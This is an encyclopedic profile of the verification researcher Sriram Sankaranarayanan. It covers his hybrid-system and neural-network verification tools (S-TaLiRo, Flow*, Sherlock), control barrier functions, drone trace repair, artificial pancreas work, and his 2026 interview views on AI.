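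If S-TaLiRo runs out of time without finding a failure, it returns the run with the lowest robustness. An engineer can use that run to see where the design has the least margin or where to search next. A later paper, *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems*, added to the tool's several search methods one that adjusts the probability of each input as results come in. The new method found failures faster and more consistently than the existing ones.

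### Proof and testing

The capacitor shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose its voltage must stay below 0.34 during the first 0.1 seconds. The true maximum is 0.339, so the circuit is safe. But the flowpipe reaches 0.344, so the proof fails, and an engineer who sees only this result cannot tell whether the circuit is unsafe or the flowpipe is too loose. Computing the flowpipe in slices of 0.01 seconds lowers its maximum to about 0.3395, and the proof then succeeds for every permitted starting voltage in the model.

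A simulation search on the same circuit would never find a failure, because there are none, but it would not prove the circuit safe however long it ran. According to the summary of an NSF grant that supported the falsification work, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, extensive simulation is "inadequate for guaranteeing safety" because a harmful defect may appear only in very rare runs.

If the limit were 0.33 volts, simulation would be the better tool, because a single run starting at 0.1 would violate the requirement and show the engineer exactly how. A flowpipe that crosses the limit shows only that a failure might be possible.

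Neither approach can settle every case because even simple safety questions about hybrid systems are undecidable in general, as Abbas and colleagues note. No algorithm can answer all of them. The two approaches can also be used together, since a search for low robustness can find the runs that come closest to failing even after a proof succeeds.

### Flow*

At Boulder, Sankaranarayanan returned to work on reachable sets with Xin Chen and Erika Ábrahám. In 2013 they published Flow*, an analyser for hybrid systems whose rates of change can be nonlinear. It encloses the possible trajectories in Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval that covers the error.

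For example, suppose x grows at a rate of x² and starts at some value x₀ between 0 and 0.1. For times t from 0 to 1, the polynomial x₀ + x₀²t is a good approximation. The method starts with a guessed interval for the error, say 0 to 0.002. Substituting the polynomial plus this interval into the equation for the rate of change and integrating gives an error between 0 and about 0.0015. Because this lies inside the guessed interval, the guess is correct for every permitted starting value and every time up to 1. The thermostat proof similarly used a guess and then a check that the guess maintains itself.

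When x₀ is 0.1 and t is 1, the Taylor model puts x between 0.110 and 0.112, and the true value is about 0.111. Both terms of the polynomial use the same x₀, so this method avoids the mismatch that loosened the capacitor's limit. Its shapes can also curve, unlike the flat faces of a template polyhedron. But the number of terms grows quickly with more variables and higher powers, and the error intervals can widen from one time step to the next until the enclosure is too loose to prove anything.

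Flow* is Sankaranarayanan's most cited paper in the index Exaly, with 277 citations by February 2024, compared with 239 for S-TaLiRo. Researchers have also applied flowpipes to problems far from control software. In 2025 a team that included Sankaranarayanan used them to predict how much biogas a wastewater treatment plant would produce. It estimated the plant's unknown properties from past records, then computed upper and lower limits on future production with a faster method suited to that model. The plant's actual output stayed within the limits throughout.

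## Research group, students and views on AI at Boulder

Sankaranarayanan belongs to two research groups in Boulder's computer science department. One is CUPLV, the programming languages and verification group, which lists nine faculty members, one postdoctoral researcher and eight doctoral students. Its recent papers are mostly about software, including tools for the programming language Rust.

His own recent work fits better in the second group, which studies cyber-physical systems. CU Boulder's *Cyber-Physical and Autonomous Systems* lists self-driving cars, power networks and implantable defibrillators among the systems the group's members study. They work with roboticists, aerospace engineers and the university's Anschutz medical school. According to CU Boulder, Sankaranarayanan's group is also extending verification to systems with human operators, using cognitive science to model what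 the operators will do.

### Students and postdoctoral researchers

Narasimhamurthy, a recent doctoral graduate who names Sankaranarayanan as her adviser, researches how to build models of autonomous systems from data. In 2022 she, Sankaranarayanan, Guillaume Berger, Kandai Watanabe and Morteza Lahijanian published an algorithm that uses data to model systems that switch between several linear rules. Given a record of temperatures in a room with a thermostat, the algorithm would work out how the room warms, how it cools, and when the heater was on.

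Souradeep Dutta, who led the neural network work described below, left Boulder for a postdoctoral position at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *Output range analysis for deep neural networks* (Dutta and Jha, 2018). Other former doctoral students of CUPLV include Aditya Zutshi, Aleksandar Chakarov, Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Taisa Kushner. Zutshi worked with Sankaranarayanan on sampled data control systems, and Kushner wrote a 2019 paper with Sankaranarayanan, Dutta and Narasimhamurthy on checking neural network models. Xin Chen, the first author of Flow*, and Sergio Mover were postdoctoral researchers in the group.

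### Finding a safe controller

*Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) presents a method for computing when a physical system should switch modes to avoid a given set of states, whereas verification usually checks whether a finished controller is safe.

Suppose a heater warms a room by 0.2 degrees a minute when it is on, and the room cools by 0.1 degrees a minute when it is off. Temperatures of 18 or below and 22 or above are unsafe. Nobody has yet decided when the heater should switch. For a temperature x, consider the function

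B(x) = max(x − 21.5, 18.5 − x)

B is negative between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees and positive outside that range. Turning the heater off at 21.5 degrees makes B fall, and so does turning it on at 18.5. A controller that follows this rule keeps B at or below zero, so the room never reaches 18 or 22 degrees.

B is a control barrier function. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is negative at every starting state.
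- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or negative, at least one mode keeps its rate of change below −λB, where λ is a fixed number.

At the edge of the safe region B is zero, so the third condition requires B to fall. Deeper inside the region, B may rise if λ is positive, but the limit on how fast it can rise tightens as B approaches zero. Where two pieces of B are equally large, as at 20 degrees in the example, a single mode has to satisfy the condition for both. B also defines the controller, which picks the mode that meets the third condition by the widest margin.

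As in the 2003 work on invariants, B is a template, and the computer has to find the numbers that fill it in. One part of the program picks numbers, and another searches for a state where the resulting function breaks a condition. Each such state rules out more candidates, and the search continues until a candidate passes or the program reaches a preset limit. One simple function may cover only a small safe region, so Kamali and colleagues compute several and join their regions. Rameez Wajid, a current doctoral student, and Sankaranarayanan have done something similar with polynomial functions.

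The test problems included an electrical converter with two or more modes of operation and a model of car speeds with six variables. These are small systems, and Kamali and her co-authors acknowledge that computing the functions still takes a lot of computation.

### Repairing failed runs

*Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute the smallest change to a recorded run that would have met the requirement. An engineer whose drone fails a test can use this to see what it should have done instead. Sankaranarayanan wrote the paper with researchers at the German Aerospace Center and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security.

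Their example is a drone landing on a ship. The drone must hold a position diagonally behind the ship for five seconds, then move above the touchdown point while turning to match the ship's heading. A temporal behavior tree describes such a task. Its leaves are requirements for single stages, and its branches specify whether the stages happen in order, happen together, or serve as fallbacks for one another. In one recorded landing, the drone seems to reach the correct line behind the ship but is slightly off it. The repair moves only that part of the flight closer to the line, which reveals a fault that is hard to spot by eye.

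The problem is difficult because the boundaries between stages are not known in advance. A direct calculation therefore needs a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a part of the tree with a possible stretch of the flight. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of recorded moments. A landing with 1,014 moments needs about a million variables for each part of the tree, and one with 25,000 needs about 625 million.

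The researchers found two ways around this. One repairs a single stage at a time and considers a larger part of the flight only if that fails. It repaired the 1,014-moment landing within 30 seconds, while the direct calculation took more than 2,000 seconds. The other uses robustness to guess which moments should satisfy which requirements, which leaves only linear programs to solve. It repaired a run of more than 25,000 moments in under ten minutes, while the direct calculation ran out of memory. Because the second method relies on guesses, its repair may not be the smallest possible.

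Both methods assume that the drone's motion is linear. Neither can make the run longer, so they would find no repair if the drone needed another ten seconds to land properly. Engineers can use a repair to correct an untrusted planner's plan or as a training example for a machine-learned planner.

### Bounding the output of a neural network

Machine-learned controllers are difficult to verify because training sets thousands of numbers inside a neural network, and reading those numbers does not reveal what the network will do. In 2017 and 2018 Sankaranarayanan worked on this problem with Dutta and with Susmit Jha and Ashish Tiwari of the research institute SRI International. Their tool, Sherlock, computes the highest and lowest outputs a network can produce for a set of inputs.

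The networks consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and a constant. It passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs 0. Take a network with two neurons that receives a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x)

The highest output is 2, at x = −1. Interval analysis bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1, which gives an upper limit of 3 for y. This limit is safe but too high, because the two neurons can never both output 1.

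An exact answer has to account for which neurons are on together. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program finds its highest output. But 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than 10³⁰. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, put all the patterns into a single problem. For a neuron with total a and output z, they write

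z ≥ a, z ≤ a + M·t, z ≥ 0, z ≤ M·(1 − t)

Here t must be 0 or 1, and M is larger than any value that can occur. Setting t = 0 forces z to equal a, so the neuron is on, and setting t = 1 forces z to be 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can often discard large groups of patterns without trying each one, although the worst case still takes exponential time.

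Sherlock speeds this up by alternating between the solver and a fast local search. In the small example, it might start at x = 0.3, where y is 0.3. The local search moves to x = 1, where y is 1 and no small change in x increases y. Sherlock then adds a tolerance chosen beforehand, here 0.05, and uses the solver to look for any input with an output of at least 1.05. The solver might return x = −0.6, where y is 1.2, and the local search continues from there to x = −1, where y is 2. When the solver proves that no input gives 2.05 or more, 2.05 becomes the guaranteed upper limit. This limit is never more than the tolerance above the true maximum.

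Dutta and colleagues compared this with giving the whole problem to the solver at once. On a single processor core, the four networks with the most neurons, apart from one of 2,340, gave these times:

| Neurons | Sherlock | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,292 | 8 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |
| 3,057 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 15 hours 1 minute |
| 3,822 | 5 hours 57 minutes | ran out of time |
| 6,845 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | ran out of time |

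The largest network was the quickest of these because the first local search happened to reach the true maximum, and the solver confirmed it immediately. On networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons, the solver alone was faster than the solver combined with local search, but both were quick. A rival tool, Reluplex, confirmed Sherlock's limits on six of the 16 test networks and stopped with an internal error on the other ten, so the test shows little about Reluplex's speed.

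In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the work, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) gave two examples of how such limits can be used. They trained a controller with 500 neurons and proved that its command always lay between about −2.69 and 3.00 for the permitted states. An engineer could compare those figures with the range a motor can accept. The researchers also took an image of a handwritten 5 and allowed a block of 50 pixels in one corner to vary. The network's score for "5" never fell below 9.62, and no other digit scored above 5.71, so no change to those pixels could alter the answer.

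### Neural networks as controllers

A limit on the command does not prove that the machine stays safe, because each command changes the state that the controller receives next. The same four researchers addressed this in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018). They trained one network to imitate the physical system and another to control it, then joined copies of the two end to end, one pair for each time step, so that Sherlock could treat them as a single large network.

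At each step, Sherlock computed a template polyhedron containing every state the system could have reached. The aim was to prove that the system would enter a target region and stay there. As in the thermostat proof, a bounded number of steps is enough to prove that the system stays there forever if the states reached later all lie inside a set reached earlier.

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated systems with two to four state variables. Computing the reachable sets took 7.5 seconds to 63 minutes, and proving that a system stayed in the target region took 2.8 seconds to almost two hours. The slowest system had only three variables.

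These proofs apply to the network that imitates the physical system. The researchers trained that network on simulations of the system's equations, so the proofs don't cover any difference between the network and the equations. The method also could not turn a failed proof into new training examples for the controller.

Other tools have since taken over this line of research, and their developers compare them in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of test problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It ran again in 2026, in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

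Large language models have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number grows exponentially with input length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten pieces. A verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all, so practical proofs need a set of inputs with enough structure to describe and analyse as a whole.

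### The artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas is a cyber-physical system in which the physical process is a person's metabolism. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, software calculates a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over time, and too much can make a person lose consciousness. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the software has to predict the effect of each dose.

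This makes the device well suited to Sankaranarayanan's methods. A reachable set, for example, could show whether any permitted combination of meals, doses and sensor errors leads to dangerously low glucose. In 2018, Dutta extended the neural network research to this problem, using networks as models of patients to control blood glucose.

Sankaranarayanan also publishes with clinicians. The Colorado Clinical and Translational Sciences Institute lists four papers with Gregory Forlenza between 2015 and 2024, and one with Raj Wadwa in 2019.

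The choice of patient model matters a great deal because exercise, illness and stress change how strongly a person responds to insulin. A model that fits a patient one day, and any proof based on it, may not apply the next. Simulated patients let researchers find dangerous failures without hurting anyone, but showing that a device is safe for real patients also requires clinical evidence.

### The 2026 interview

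Sankaranarayanan gave his views on AI in an interview with CU Boulder when he became chair. He described understanding speech and producing natural language as "dream problems" that computer scientists had hoped to solve throughout his 25 years in the field. He said that AI systems now do both amazingly well, and that the solutions came within a very short time. He also thought it was the best time to be a computer scientist, despite layoffs and graduates struggling to find work.

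His main technical observation was that people do not understand these systems as they understand other engineered objects. An aircraft mechanic can explain what a particular wire does, but nobody can do the same for a large language model. Sherlock shows that some guarantees are possible without such an explanation, since it computes bounds on a network's output without determining what any neuron does. However, it did this for networks with a few thousand neurons and a precisely stated requirement. Chatbots use much larger networks, and no simple numerical limit defines a good answer.

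He also said that AI-written code is creating an enormous amount of "technical debt", the future work programmers create by choosing a quick solution over one that is easy to maintain. Companies will eventually have to decide how to maintain billions of lines of such code. People can already see the volume of code growing, but the size of the debt depends on how much of the code stays in use and how well future tools can repair it.

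Sankaranarayanan believes that companies going "all in on AI" have misjudged how many people they need and will need more, particularly people who are good at troubleshooting, performance, reliability and security. He introduced this forecast with "I feel like" and gave no figures. His argument is strongest if the cost of writing code falls faster than the cost of checking and maintaining it, because more code would then mean more work for people. If AI improves just as quickly at troubleshooting, the extra code may not create those jobs. Savings in the first months after a layoff don't show whether he is right, since maintenance costs arrive later. He has spent his career on software reliability, which gives his view some weight, but he also leads a department that trains the people he expects companies to need.

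He was more certain about the limits of computation: "The things we know are fundamentally hard will remain so, even with AI." His example was the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. No known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. If P is not equal to NP, as is conjectured, then no such algorithm exists for people or AI to find.

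Even then, a problem that is hard in general can be easy in a particular case. Verifying neural networks is hard in the same technical sense, but Sherlock handled its largest network in less than four minutes. If his claim is right, AI could still be very useful on hard problems by finding methods that work for the cases people care about.

Sankaranarayanan wants the department's computer scientists to help researchers across the university deal with AI in their own subjects. He said that very large enrolments three years earlier had left the department no room for structural changes, but that it can now consider new degrees and a different curriculum.
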